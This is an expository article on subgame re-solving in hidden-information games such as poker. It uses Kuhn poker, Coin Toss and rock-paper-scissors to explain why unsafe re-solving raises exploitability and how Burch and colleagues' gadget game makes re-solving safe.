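# Safe and unsafe subgame re-solving in games with hidden information

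## What is re-solving, and how is a strategy judged when information is hidden?

Re-solving, also called subgame solving, is a method by which a game-playing program computes a new strategy for the part of a game that play has reached and uses it in place of one prepared beforehand. It matters most in games with hidden information, especially poker, where players cannot see each other's cards and the whole game is often too large to solve in advance. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a solver first computes a rough strategy for the entire game, called the *blueprint*, and the program then refines it during play for whatever part of the game it has entered. Libratus and DeepStack, two programs that beat professional poker players, both re-solve during play.

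Chess programs have always done something similar without harm, but in poker the refinement can make a program easier to beat than if it had kept to its blueprint. Re-solving is called *safe* if it comes with a proof that the full strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, and *unsafe* if it doesn't. We need some terms to explain what "exploitable" means and why a poker position is hard to analyze on its own.

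### The game as a tree

Game theorists draw a game such as poker as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branching point is a position where a player moves or a chance event occurs, such as dealing a card, and each tip is an ending with a payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so one number at each ending gives both players' payoffs.

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a very small poker game that is still used as a test case. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. In this example, the opponent acts first and the program second. The opponent either passes or bets one more chip. If the opponent bets, the program can fold and lose its chip, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips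 from the other. If the opponent passes, the program can also pass, and the player with the higher card wins one chip. The program can instead bet, and the opponent then folds or calls. There are six possible deals, each with four points where a player may have to decide, so the game tree has 24 decision positions.

The players cannot tell all of these positions apart. An opponent who holds the King at the start does not know whether the program has the Jack or the Queen. An *information set* contains all the positions that a player cannot tell apart when acting. The player must therefore choose each action with the same probability at every position in the set, as Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues point out in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Kuhn's game has 12 information sets, six for each player, with two positions in each.

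A *public state* is coarser and includes every position consistent with what both players have openly seen. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, define it from the viewpoint of an outside observer who sees none of the private cards. In Kuhn's game, "the opponent has bet" is a public state containing six positions, one for each deal.

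Good play needs some randomness, since an opponent who bets only with the King reveals it by betting. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over complete plans. Each player here has 64 plans, because there are two actions at each of six information sets. A *behaviour strategy* randomises separately at each information set, so it takes only six numbers and is easier to work with. The two are equivalent under *perfect recall*, meaning that no player forgets what they saw or did. Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy then has a behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability. Almost all of the theory of re-solving assumes perfect recall.

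### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opposing strategy. When each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. Programs for two-player zero-sum games aim for an equilibrium strategy because it guarantees at least the value of the game, whatever the other side does.

Kuhn's game has a family of equilibria, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak poker players, tabulates them. The opponent, who acts first, bets the Jack as a bluff with some probability α between 0 and 1/3, bets the King three times as often, and always passes the Queen. If the opponent bets, the program folds the Jack, calls with the King, and calls with the Queen one time in three. After a pass, it always bets the King and bets the Jack one time in three. Acting first is a disadvantage, and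 the opponent loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

If the program changes only one thing and always folds the Queen to a bet, its average result against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium stays the same. But an opponent who notices can start betting every Jack and passing every King. A bet with the Jack used to earn −1 on average, the same as passing it, but now earns −1/2 because the program always folds the Queen. The opponent holds the Jack in a third of all hands, so its average result improves by 1/6 of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to +1/9.

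That sixth of a chip is the *exploitability* of the program's strategy: how much more the strategy loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy would. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it, for a strategy σ, as

$$\text{exp}(\sigma) = u(\sigma^*) - u(\sigma, BR(\sigma)),$$

where u is the program's expected payoff, σ* is an equilibrium and BR(σ) is a best response to σ. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero.

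Poker researchers usually measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets, and the small blind is half its size. A player who folds every hand therefore loses 500 and 1,000 mbb alternately, an average of 750 mbb/h. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 50 mbb/h.

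A win rate against one opponent does not measure exploitability. Provost and colleagues, who work for a company that sells poker training, distinguish actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent from sound actions played at the wrong frequency, which lose nothing until an opponent adjusts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player. Folding every Queen is the same sort of error, and no match against an equilibrium player would reveal it, however long. Matches are also noisy. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a player with an edge of 0.01 bets per hand would need over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Exploitability is therefore the better test of whether re-solving has made a strategy worse, when the game is small enough to compute an exact best response.

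### Counterfactual value

Exploitability belongs to a strategy for the whole game. A program that wants to change its play in one place needs a local measure, and the one in use is *counterfactual value*: what an information set is worth to a player who plays to reach it, given how chance and the other player act. For player p at information set I,

$$v_p(I) = \frac{\sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-p}(h)\, u_p(h)}{\sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-p}(h)}.$$

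Here h runs over the positions in I, u_p(h) is the player's expected payoff from h onwards, and π₋ₚ(h) is the probability that chance and the other player make the moves that lead to h. The formula leaves out the player's own earlier choices, which would cancel anyway because, under perfect recall, they are the same for every position in I. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, call this the "what-if" value. They omit the denominator, which rescales the value without changing which action is best.

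Take the opponent in Kuhn's game, holding the Queen and having just bet. In equilibrium this never happens, so an ordinary expected value would weight it by zero. The counterfactual value is perfectly well defined. The program has the Jack or the King, each deal having probability 1/6. The Jack folds, which earns the opponent 1, and the King calls, which costs it 2:

$$v = \frac{\tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot (-2)}{\tfrac16 + \tfrac16} = -\tfrac12.$$

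Passing the Queen is worth −1/3 of a chip to the opponent, which is why the opponent does not bet it. The same calculation for each card gives the opponent's values below, in chips, assuming it plays its best after a pass.

| Opponent's card | Value of passing | Value of betting, program calls with one Queen in three | Value of betting, program folds every Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
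| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 | 1 |

Folding every Queen does damage in only one cell, the Jack in the last column, where betting has become worth more than passing. Betting with the King has become worth less, but this does not offset the damage, because an opponent with the King can pass instead.

### Why a chess program can start from the current position

In chess, where no information is hidden, the best continuation depends only on the current position and what can follow it, not on how the players got there. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) note in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that minimax, alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search all work forward from the single current state. This can save a lot of memory, because a program can solve one piece of the game, discard the answer and compute it again if needed.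 Burch and colleagues calculate that cutting a game of S states halfway to its end leaves pieces of about √S states each. A method of this kind solved checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ states.

When the program holds the Queen in Kuhn's game and faces a bet, its decision depends on the opponent's *range*, the probability of each private hand the opponent could hold at this point, given the opponent's strategy. In equilibrium the range is one quarter Jack and three quarters King, so calling earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If the opponent bet every Jack and every King, the range would be even, calling would average zero, and the program should always call. If the opponent bet only Kings, the program should always fold. The cards and the bet are the same in all three cases, but the right decision depends on how the opponent would play hands it does not hold this time, which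 depends in turn on what the opponent expects the program to do. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) call this recursive reasoning in *DeepStack*, and give it as the reason why one cannot easily reason about such positions in isolation.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the game that most of this research concerns, is far too large to solve all at once. Two players receive two private cards each, shared cards appear over three further rounds, and at any turn a player may bet almost any amount up to everything they have. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the version that programs played in the annual computer competition, with blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000. It has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ after merging card combinations that are strategically identical. A standard solver would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes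 of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

Most of that size comes from letting players bet any whole number of dollars. An earlier competition used $1 and $2 blinds with $400 stacks. Those stacks are also 200 big blinds deep but allow fewer whole-dollar bets, so that game has only about 10⁴⁸ information sets. The limit version, with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴, and researchers have essentially solved it as a whole.

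### Abstraction, blueprint and subgame

Programs instead solve a smaller game that resembles the real one, called an *abstraction*. It can merge similar bets, since the difference between $99 and $101 matters little with a $20,000 stack, and it can merge hands. Zinkevich and colleagues, working on the limit game, sorted hands into ten buckets per round by their chances of winning, which cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷. Their solution was exploitable by only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand inside the abstract game.

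A guarantee that holds inside the abstract game may not hold against a real opponent, who doesn't have to stay within it. Moravčík and colleagues tested four abstraction-based programs, including top entrants in the 2016 computer competition, using a technique that finds a lower bound on how much a strategy can lose. All four could lose more than 3,000 mbb/h, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

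The blueprint is usually the solution of the abstraction, carried over to the full game. Brown and Sandholm use the word for any approximate strategy for the whole game, however it was obtained, and their methods do not require it to be good. Re-solving then computes a new strategy for the part of the game that play has reached, in finer detail, with more bet sizes and less merging of hands.

That part has to be a *subgame*. In chess, a subgame is one position and everything that can follow it, but this definition doesn't work when information is hidden. Suppose that in Kuhn's game the opponent has bet with the King and the program holds the Queen. The program cannot distinguish this position from the one where the opponent has bet with the Jack, so the two form an information set, and the program must play the same strategy in both. A subgame that began from only one of them would split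 that set, and the program would be choosing an action for one position without considering the other. Burch and colleagues therefore define a subgame as a set of trees that, if it contains a position, also contains every position that can follow it and every position that at least one player cannot tell apart from it. They apply the second condition to both players at every position, including the player whose turn it is not, so that the subgame is consistent with what each side knows when it begins.

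In poker, a public state and everything that follows it form a subgame. In Kuhn's game, for example, one subgame consists of all six positions after a bet and what follows them, not the King-against-Queen position alone. A subgame therefore has several starting positions rather than one. Before a solver can work on it, someone has to decide how likely each starting position is or let the opponent influence those probabilities. Much of the theory of safe re-solving concerns that choice.

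### The solver

Most re-solving methods use *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), an algorithm that Zinkevich and colleagues introduced. CFR plays the game against itself over many rounds. At each information set, it keeps a running total of each action's *regret*, which is how much more counterfactual value the action would have earned than the strategy in use. This value is weighted by the probability that chance and the other player lead to that information set. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, so information sets that the player seldom visits still receive updates, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses. In the next round, CFR chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If calling has a regret of 3 and folding a regret of 1, it calls three quarters of the time. If no action has positive regret, it picks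 at random. The strategies of single rounds may not converge, but their average does. Once both players' average regret is below ε, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round. Both algorithms often do much better in practice than the worst-case bound, according to *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025). CFR also suits re-solving because it computes the counterfactual values at every public state as it runs.

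### Planning before and after observing

A blueprint is a plan that a solver fixed before anyone saw a card. Re-solving chooses again after the program has observed something. Decision theorists have studied the same contrast in a more general form, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on a theory that Wei Dai first described in 2009, sets it out. An *updateless* agent compares whole policies, each a complete mapping from observations to actions, using the beliefs it had before observing anything, and acts on the winner:

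$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

An *updateful* agent waits for its observation o, revises its beliefs and then picks the best action from there:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o].$$

A policy that ranks highest in the first comparison is *ex ante optimal*. Poker players have no agreed prior over opponents, so game theorists usually rank strategies by the payoff each one gets when the opponent plays the best response to it. Equilibrium strategies are ex ante optimal under that ranking.

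The two procedures agree for a decision-maker with perfect recall whose policy nobody else reacts to, because the action the best plan prescribes after an observation is still the best one once the observation has been made. They can disagree when someone responds to the policy itself. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her. Once he has stolen, retaliating only makes her worse off, so an updateful Alice doesn't do it. Bob can foresee this, so he steals. If Bob knows that she will follow through, he doesn't steal, and she rarely has to retaliate.

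The Queen in Kuhn's game is a milder case. If a program assumes the opponent's range is the equilibrium one and considers only how to respond to the current bet, it finds that calling and folding are both worth −1, so it may fold every time. It can single out calling one time in three only by comparing whole strategies against an opponent who is free to start betting every Jack.

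## Why can re-solving only the part reached make a program easier to beat?

With the Queen in Kuhn's game, the program could go wrong because folding and calling looked equally good. Brown and Sandholm show a worse problem in Coin Toss, a game small enough to work out in full. There the re-solver finds one clearly best answer, and that answer makes the program easier to beat than its blueprint was.

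### The Coin Toss game

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent then chooses Sell or Play. Sell is worth 0.50 to the opponent if the coin shows heads and −0.50 if it shows tails. (In the paper, Sell leads to a subgame of its own, but only that subgame's value matters here.) After Play, the program guesses how the coin landed. The opponent loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong. The program may also forfeit, which gives the opponent 1 whatever the coin shows.

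Suppose the program never forfeits and guesses heads with probability q. Play then earns the opponent 1 − 2q on heads and 2q − 1 on tails. A best-responding opponent looks at the coin and takes whichever action pays more, so on average it gets

$$\tfrac12\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-2q\right)+\tfrac12\max\left(-\tfrac12,\;2q-1\right)=\left|q-\tfrac14\right|.$$

The program should therefore guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, which holds the opponent to an average of 0. It can't do better, because the opponent can average 0 by always selling. The program guesses tails more often, even though the coin is fair, because selling is worth more to the opponent with heads than with tails. With heads, the opponent can sell for 0.50, so the program loses nothing by letting Play be worth 0.50 too. With tails, the opponent loses 0.50 by selling, so the program has to make Play lose 0.50 as well.

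Now swap the two Sell values, so that selling is worth −0.50 on heads and 0.50 on tails. Nothing after Play has changed: the positions, the guesses and the payoffs are all the same. But the program should now guess heads 75% of the time, and if it kept to 25% the opponent could average 0.50. An analysis confined to what follows Play cannot tell the two games apart, so it cannot be right in both. (A later passage of Brown and Sandholm's paper gives 75% as the answer to the original game. That is a slip, and 75% belongs to the swapped version.)

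### Re-solving from a poor blueprint

Suppose that in the program's blueprint, the opponent chooses Play three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. After Play, the program guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm chose a blueprint with obvious faults to keep the example simple.

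Unsafe re-solving assumes that both sides followed the blueprint up to this point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin shows heads after Play is

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{Play})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac35.$$

If heads has a 60% chance, guessing heads earns the program 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, guessing tails earns −0.2 and forfeiting earns −1, so the only solution is to guess heads every time. The table shows how much the opponent can earn against each strategy in the original game, where selling is worth 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails.

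| Program's strategy after Play | Opponent's value of Play on heads | Opponent's value of Play on tails | Opponent's best-response average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solution: always heads | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always tails | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Optimal: heads 25%, tails 75% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The opponent's best plan against the blueprint is to sell every heads and play every tails, which averages 0.50. After re-solving, the same plan averages 0.75. The value of the game is 0, so these averages are also the exploitabilities. Re-solving has therefore made the program 50% more exploitable, even though it eliminated the forfeits, which were a plain mistake.

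When the opponent plays only tails, the program's 60% belief is false, since the coin never shows heads after Play. But the program cannot detect this before it guesses. Kubíček and colleagues point out more generally that if the opponent has departed from the assumed strategy, the game looks exactly the same to the program, but the solution it computed performs very differently.

The solver made no error in its own terms. Against an opponent who really does follow the blueprint, always guessing heads improves the program's result by 0.25 per game, from a loss of 1/16 to a gain of 3/16. Its worst case gets worse by the same 0.25. The two results differ because the solver was minimising

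$$0.6\,(1-2q)+0.4\,(2q-1),$$

in which the weights on heads and tails are fixed. In the full game, the opponent sets those weights when it decides which coins to play. Making Play terrible on heads gains the program nothing once the opponent sells every heads, while the price, a value of 1 on tails, is one the opponent can collect every time.

The opponent can exploit a strategy that the program computes only after the opponent has moved, provided the opponent can predict it. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, assume that the opponent knows the program's algorithm. They mention the argument that an adversary would eventually work out the policy in repeated play. In Coin Toss that would not take long, because the program re-solves from the same blueprint to the same answer in every game. An opponent who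 never adapts won't exploit the re-solved strategy, which is one reason why unsafe re-solving can score well in practice.

### Re-solving from an equilibrium blueprint

Re-solving only the part reached can make a program easier to beat even when the blueprint is perfect, as Burch and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses first, without revealing its choice, and then the program chooses. The program's move is a subgame with three starting positions, one for each choice the opponent may have made.

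In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose the program's blueprint is this equilibrium, and the program discards its own strategy and re-solves for a new one, with a correct belief about how the opponent plays. Against the opponent's mixture, rock, paper and scissors all earn 0 on average, so every strategy is a solution, including "always rock". If the solver returns "always rock", the opponent can switch to paper and win 1 every time.

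In equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors each have a counterfactual value of 0 for the opponent. Against a program that always plays rock, the values are 0, 1 and −1, so the opponent can gain by playing paper. The re-solver used only the average of these values, weighted by thirds, which is still 0. A safe method has to limit each of the three values separately.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, use the same rock-paper-scissors game to show that re-solving can fail even with a single equilibrium and, in this form of the game, a single subgame. Many games have several equilibria, so a re-solver might pick one for the subgame that doesn't fit the one used earlier, or pick equilibria in different subgames that don't balance each other, but neither problem can explain the failure in this game.

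The tie arises because a player can mix two actions in a best response only if both earn the same. Wherever the program's equilibrium strategy is random, the actions it mixes must therefore tie against the opponent's equilibrium range. The Queen in Kuhn's game was one such tie, and Coin Toss has another. In its equilibria, the opponent plays equally often with heads and with tails, so a program that assumed one of these equilibria would believe the coin is heads with 50% probability and find that both guesses earn 0. The subgame alone would give it no reason to guess heads 25% of the time, as it needs to.

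A simple rule for breaking ties doesn't solve the problem. Splitting evenly among tied actions happens to be right in rock-paper-scissors, but in Coin Toss it means guessing heads half the time, which concedes 0.25. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) changes rock-paper-scissors so that the winner takes 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is then 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and a program that plays equal thirds loses a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock. Each action is worth 0 in equilibrium, so the program can't work out the proportions from the values.

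Real solvers only approximate an equilibrium, and the small error can turn a tie between actions into a definite wrong answer. In their 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues suppose the solver estimates that the opponent in this modified game plays 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Rock and paper are then each worth 0.0001 points to the program, and scissors is worth −0.0004. Always playing paper is now a solution, but it loses 2 points a game to an opponent who plays scissors.

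Sometimes the right way to break a tie depends on a subgame that play never reached. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, construct a game in which the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and a public chance event then puts the program in one of two situations. The program names a side, and the opponent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. The program is safe if its probabilities of naming heads in the two situations average one half. For example, it can always name heads in one if it always names tails in the other. A program that re-solves each situation separately finds heads and tails tied in both. If it settles on heads in both, the opponent wins every game by choosing heads.

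Remembering earlier choices only partly solves this problem. Šustr and colleagues describe an algorithm that names heads in whichever of the two situations it meets first, stores that choice, and names tails in the other from then on. A researcher who asked for its move in both situations, in either order, would record a strategy with zero exploitability. But the algorithm always names heads in its first game, so an opponent who chooses heads is certain to win that game.

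### False beliefs and unbroken ties

These examples fail for different reasons. In Coin Toss with the poor blueprint, the program's belief leads to a single solution, but the opponent can make the belief false by changing which coins it plays. In rock-paper-scissors, the belief is correct as long as the opponent stays in equilibrium, but it leaves every strategy tied, so the subgame gives the program no way to identify a strategy that would still do well if the opponent changed its own. Correcting the belief in Coin Toss from 60% to 50% would only replace the first problem with the second. "Always heads" would no longer be the only solution, but it would still be one, and it would still concede 0.75.

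Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In what they call the backward dependence problem, the value of a decision depends on how the other player acted earlier. This is the difficulty the program had with the Queen in Kuhn's game. It arises even between partners, such as two players who try to name the same side of a coin when the second cannot see the first one's choice. Partners can remove the problem by announcing their strategies as they play, and can then find the best joint plan.

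In a version of the game with announcements, the player who moves later can choose any best response to what it has heard. It can "slack off", in Sokota and colleagues' phrase, because the earlier player has already committed and cannot change strategy to punish it. The original game has no such commitment. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the announced game can correspond to a strategy that is as exploitable as possible in the original. Unsafe re-solving treats the blueprint as if it were an announcement of this kind.

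Their remedy addresses only the ties. They add a small bonus for randomising to each player's payoff, which gives every subgame exactly one solution. They tested this on the modified rock-paper-scissors game. Without the bonus, exploitability fell towards zero in the announced game but stayed high in the original. With a bonus that shrank gradually during the computation, it fell towards zero in both. Removing the ties was enough to remove the failure, which is good evidence that ties are a cause in their own right.

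In Coin Toss, the bonus gives the program a single best mix, but that mix is extremely sensitive to the program's belief about the coin. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the opponent's equilibrium range after Play is about 49.7% heads instead of 50%, which makes guessing heads 25% of the time the best mix. A program that put heads at 50.3% would guess heads 75% of the time and concede 0.50. If it started from the poor blueprint's 60%, a bonus of this size would make almost no difference, and the program would still guess heads practically every time.

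The harm either cause can do depends on how much the opponent can still do once the subgame has begun. Ganzfried and Sandholm express this as a condition. If every strategy with exploitability above ε in the full game also has exploitability above δ within the subgame, then any solution accurate to within δ in the subgame is accurate to within ε in the full game. If the opponent's only earlier move is to choose openly which of several games to play, ε equals δ, and re-solving does no harm. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has no moves left, so ε is 1 even if the solver is perfect.

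Coin Toss is at the same extreme, because the opponent never acts again after Play. Poker usually lies between the extremes. After a bet on an early round, the opponent can still punish some bad strategies with later bets, so a solver working only on the subgame will avoid those strategies. But it may not avoid strategies that the opponent can punish only by reaching the subgame with different cards. Ganzfried and Sandholm call their condition "admittedly somewhat trivial", and it gives no way to find ε for a large game. They write that in complicated games it may be hard to know how much the earlier play matters to what follows.

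## What constraint makes re-solving safe?

In 2013, Burch and colleagues found a condition that makes re-solving safe. At each information set from which the opponent can enter the subgame, the re-solved strategy must make the subgame worth no more to the opponent than it was under the blueprint. If it does, the full strategy is no more exploitable than before. The condition uses only these blueprint values, so it doesn't require knowing how much the earlier play matters.

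### The condition and its proof

Let σ be the program's blueprint and σ′ the strategy that plays the new solution inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. Write BV_I(σ) for the counterfactual value of the opponent's information set I when the opponent plays as well as possible against σ from I onwards. Theorem 1 of Burch and colleagues is then

$$BV_I(\sigma')\le BV_I(\sigma)\ \text{ for every starting set } I \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{exp}(\sigma')\le \text{exp}(\sigma).$$

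The old values BV_I(σ) act as limits. They are calculated as if the opponent plays its best even from information sets that its current plan avoids. An ordinary best response can do anything at information sets it never reaches, so its value there could be too low.

In Kuhn's game, the limits determine how often the program should call with the Queen. Against the equilibrium blueprint, betting is worth −1 to an opponent with the Jack and 7/6 to one with the King, and these values are the limits. If the program still folds every Jack, calls with every King, and calls with the Queen with probability c, then betting the Jack is worth (−1 − 3c)/2, which stays within its limit only if c is at least 1/3. Betting the King is worth (2 + c)/2, which stays within its limit only if c is at most 1/3. Together, the limits require c to be exactly 1/3, which breaks the tie between calling and folding.

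The proof works backwards from the subgame to the start of the game. By assumption, the opponent's values have not risen at the subgame's starting information sets. The values are also unchanged at information sets from which play can no longer enter the subgame, because the program's strategy there is the same.

The same argument applies to an opponent information set one step earlier, where each action leads only to places already covered. The value of an action is an average over what can follow it, weighted by the probabilities of chance and of the program's moves. Re-solving changed nothing before the subgame, so these weights are the same under σ and σ′, and no action is worth more than before. The opponent picks the best action, so its value at this information set cannot rise either. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that the opponent's counterfactual value does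 not rise there, and because the opponent has made no choices yet, that value is its expected payoff against the program.

The same argument covers a program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches, because the induction can start from the boundaries of all the subgames at once. Each subgame's limits come from the same blueprint, so separate solutions cannot combine to give the opponent more than it could get against the blueprint.

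Burch's doctoral thesis, *Time and Space* (2017), gives a shorter argument. The subgame's contribution to the opponent's expected payoff is a sum of terms, each the counterfactual value of an information set multiplied by the probability that the opponent plays to reach it. The opponent chooses those probabilities, but if none of the values has risen, any choice gives a sum no larger than the same choice gave before re-solving.

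Kubíček and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that also gives a lower bound on the program's gain. The program gains at least the drop in each value, multiplied by how often the opponent's new best response plays into that information set. Lowering a value that the opponent would never collect may therefore gain nothing.

### The gadget game

Burch and colleagues build the limits into the rules of a slightly larger game, now usually called a *gadget game*, so that an ordinary solver such as CFR can find a strategy that stays within the limits.

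The gadget game begins with a chance event that selects one of the subgame's starting positions. Position h has probability

$$P(h)=\frac{\pi_{-\text{opp}}(h)}{k},\qquad k=\sum_{h'}\pi_{-\text{opp}}(h'),$$

where π₋ₒₚₚ(h) is the weight from the formula for counterfactual value, which leaves out the opponent's own past choices. In Coin Toss, the program has not acted before the opponent chooses Play, so heads and tails each get probability 1/2 and k is 1. The blueprint's figures for how often the opponent plays each side, which gave unsafe re-solving its 60% belief in heads, no longer enter the calculation.

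The opponent then sees the private information it would have at that point and chooses whether to stop and take the old value BV_I(σ) or continue into the subgame. This choice, which does not exist in the real game, stands in for everything the opponent could have done earlier. By continuing with some hands and stopping with others, the opponent can bring very different ranges into the subgame, so the program has to find a strategy that works against all of them.

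The last step is to multiply every payoff, including the payoff for stopping, by k. This undoes the division that made the starting probabilities add up to 1. For example, if chance and the program lead to two starting positions with probabilities 0.02 and 0.06, k is their sum, 0.08. The gadget game then starts from them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and an ending worth 10 chips counts as 0.8.

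The scaling multiplies all payoffs by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which strategies are best. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) proves that it makes the opponent's counterfactual values, without the denominator, the same in the gadget game as in the full game, whatever strategy the program plays. The same does not hold for the program's own values, because they depend on the opponent's range, which in the gadget game results from the invented choice to stop or continue.

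Every exact solution of the gadget game satisfies the condition in Theorem 1. To see why, write w_I for the payoff from stopping before scaling, and π_I for the total probability that chance and the program lead to the positions in I. Against a strategy σ′, the opponent's best result is

$$\sum_I \pi_I\,\max\bigl(w_I,\;BV_I(\sigma')\bigr).$$

The opponent can always stop, so it can guarantee itself the sum of the π_I w_I. The program can keep the opponent from getting more by playing the blueprint, because continuing is then also worth w_I. This sum is therefore the value of the gadget game, and every solution for the program must achieve it. Each maximum is at least w_I, so the total can equal the sum only if every maximum equals w_I wherever chance and the program can lead, which means that BV_I(σ′) is at most w_I there. Conversely, any strategy that stays within all these limits is a solution.

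Once the solver has finished, the program keeps its own strategy and discards the opponent's. To re-solve, it needs only the limits and the probabilities of its own earlier moves, not the blueprint's strategy inside the subgame. According to Brown and Sandholm, the method was originally meant to let a program store a few values for each subgame and reconstruct a strategy when it needed one. Improving a poor blueprint was a secondary use.

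### The solutions in Coin Toss

Against the blueprint in Coin Toss, Play is worth 0 to the opponent on heads and 0.50 on tails, so these are the payoffs for stopping. Let the program guess heads with probability h and tails with probability t, and forfeit the rest of the time. Play is then worth 1 − 2h on heads and 1 − 2t on tails. The limits require

$$1-2h\le 0,\qquad 1-2t\le \tfrac12,$$

so the program must guess heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. If it never forfeits, it can guess heads anywhere from 50% to 75% of the time. The table compares some of the solutions with strategies that break a limit.

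| Program's strategy after Play | Opponent's value on heads (limit 0) | Opponent's value on tails (limit 0.50) | Opponent's best-response average | Solution of the gadget game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: heads 50%, tails 25%, forfeit 25% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Heads 75%, tails 25% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Always heads (the unsafe solution) | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
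| Always tails | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | No |
| Optimal: heads 25%, tails 75% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | No |

For any solution, the opponent's best plan is to sell heads and play tails, which earns it 0.75 − t on average. This average lies between 0.25 and 0.50, depending on which solution the solver returns, so the program may get as much as half of the possible improvement or none of it. It could also keep forfeiting a quarter of the time, although forfeiting is never better than guessing. All these strategies have the same value inside the gadget game because the opponent can do no better against any of them than to stop, whichever side the coin landed on.

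The best strategy in the full game is not a solution of the gadget game, because it makes Play worth 0.50 on heads, where the limit is 0. That excess is harmless only because of the value of selling, which the gadget game leaves out. The condition in Theorem 1 is sufficient for safety but not necessary. "Always tails" also breaks a limit, yet it would halve the program's exploitability.

In rock-paper-scissors, the limits can be exactly right or useless, depending on the blueprint. If the blueprint is the equilibrium, all three limits are 0 and only playing each move a third of the time satisfies them, so the gadget game removes the tie that made unsafe re-solving fail. Kubíček and colleagues consider a blueprint that always plays rock. The limits are then 0 for an opponent who chose rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only always playing rock holds an opponent who chose scissors to −1,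 so the solver must return the same poor strategy, which is technically safe because it is no worse than the blueprint.

### When the values or the solution are approximate

In a large game, the stored values are usually estimates, and the solver stops before it reaches an exact solution. Burch and colleagues show that exploitability then rises by at most

$$(N-1)\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R.$$

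N is the number of opponent information sets at the start of the subgame, and ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy inside the gadget game. The limits come from the two strategies playing against each other, so a limit can be lower than the best-response value. ε_S is the largest such shortfall at any starting set, weighted by how often chance and the program lead there.

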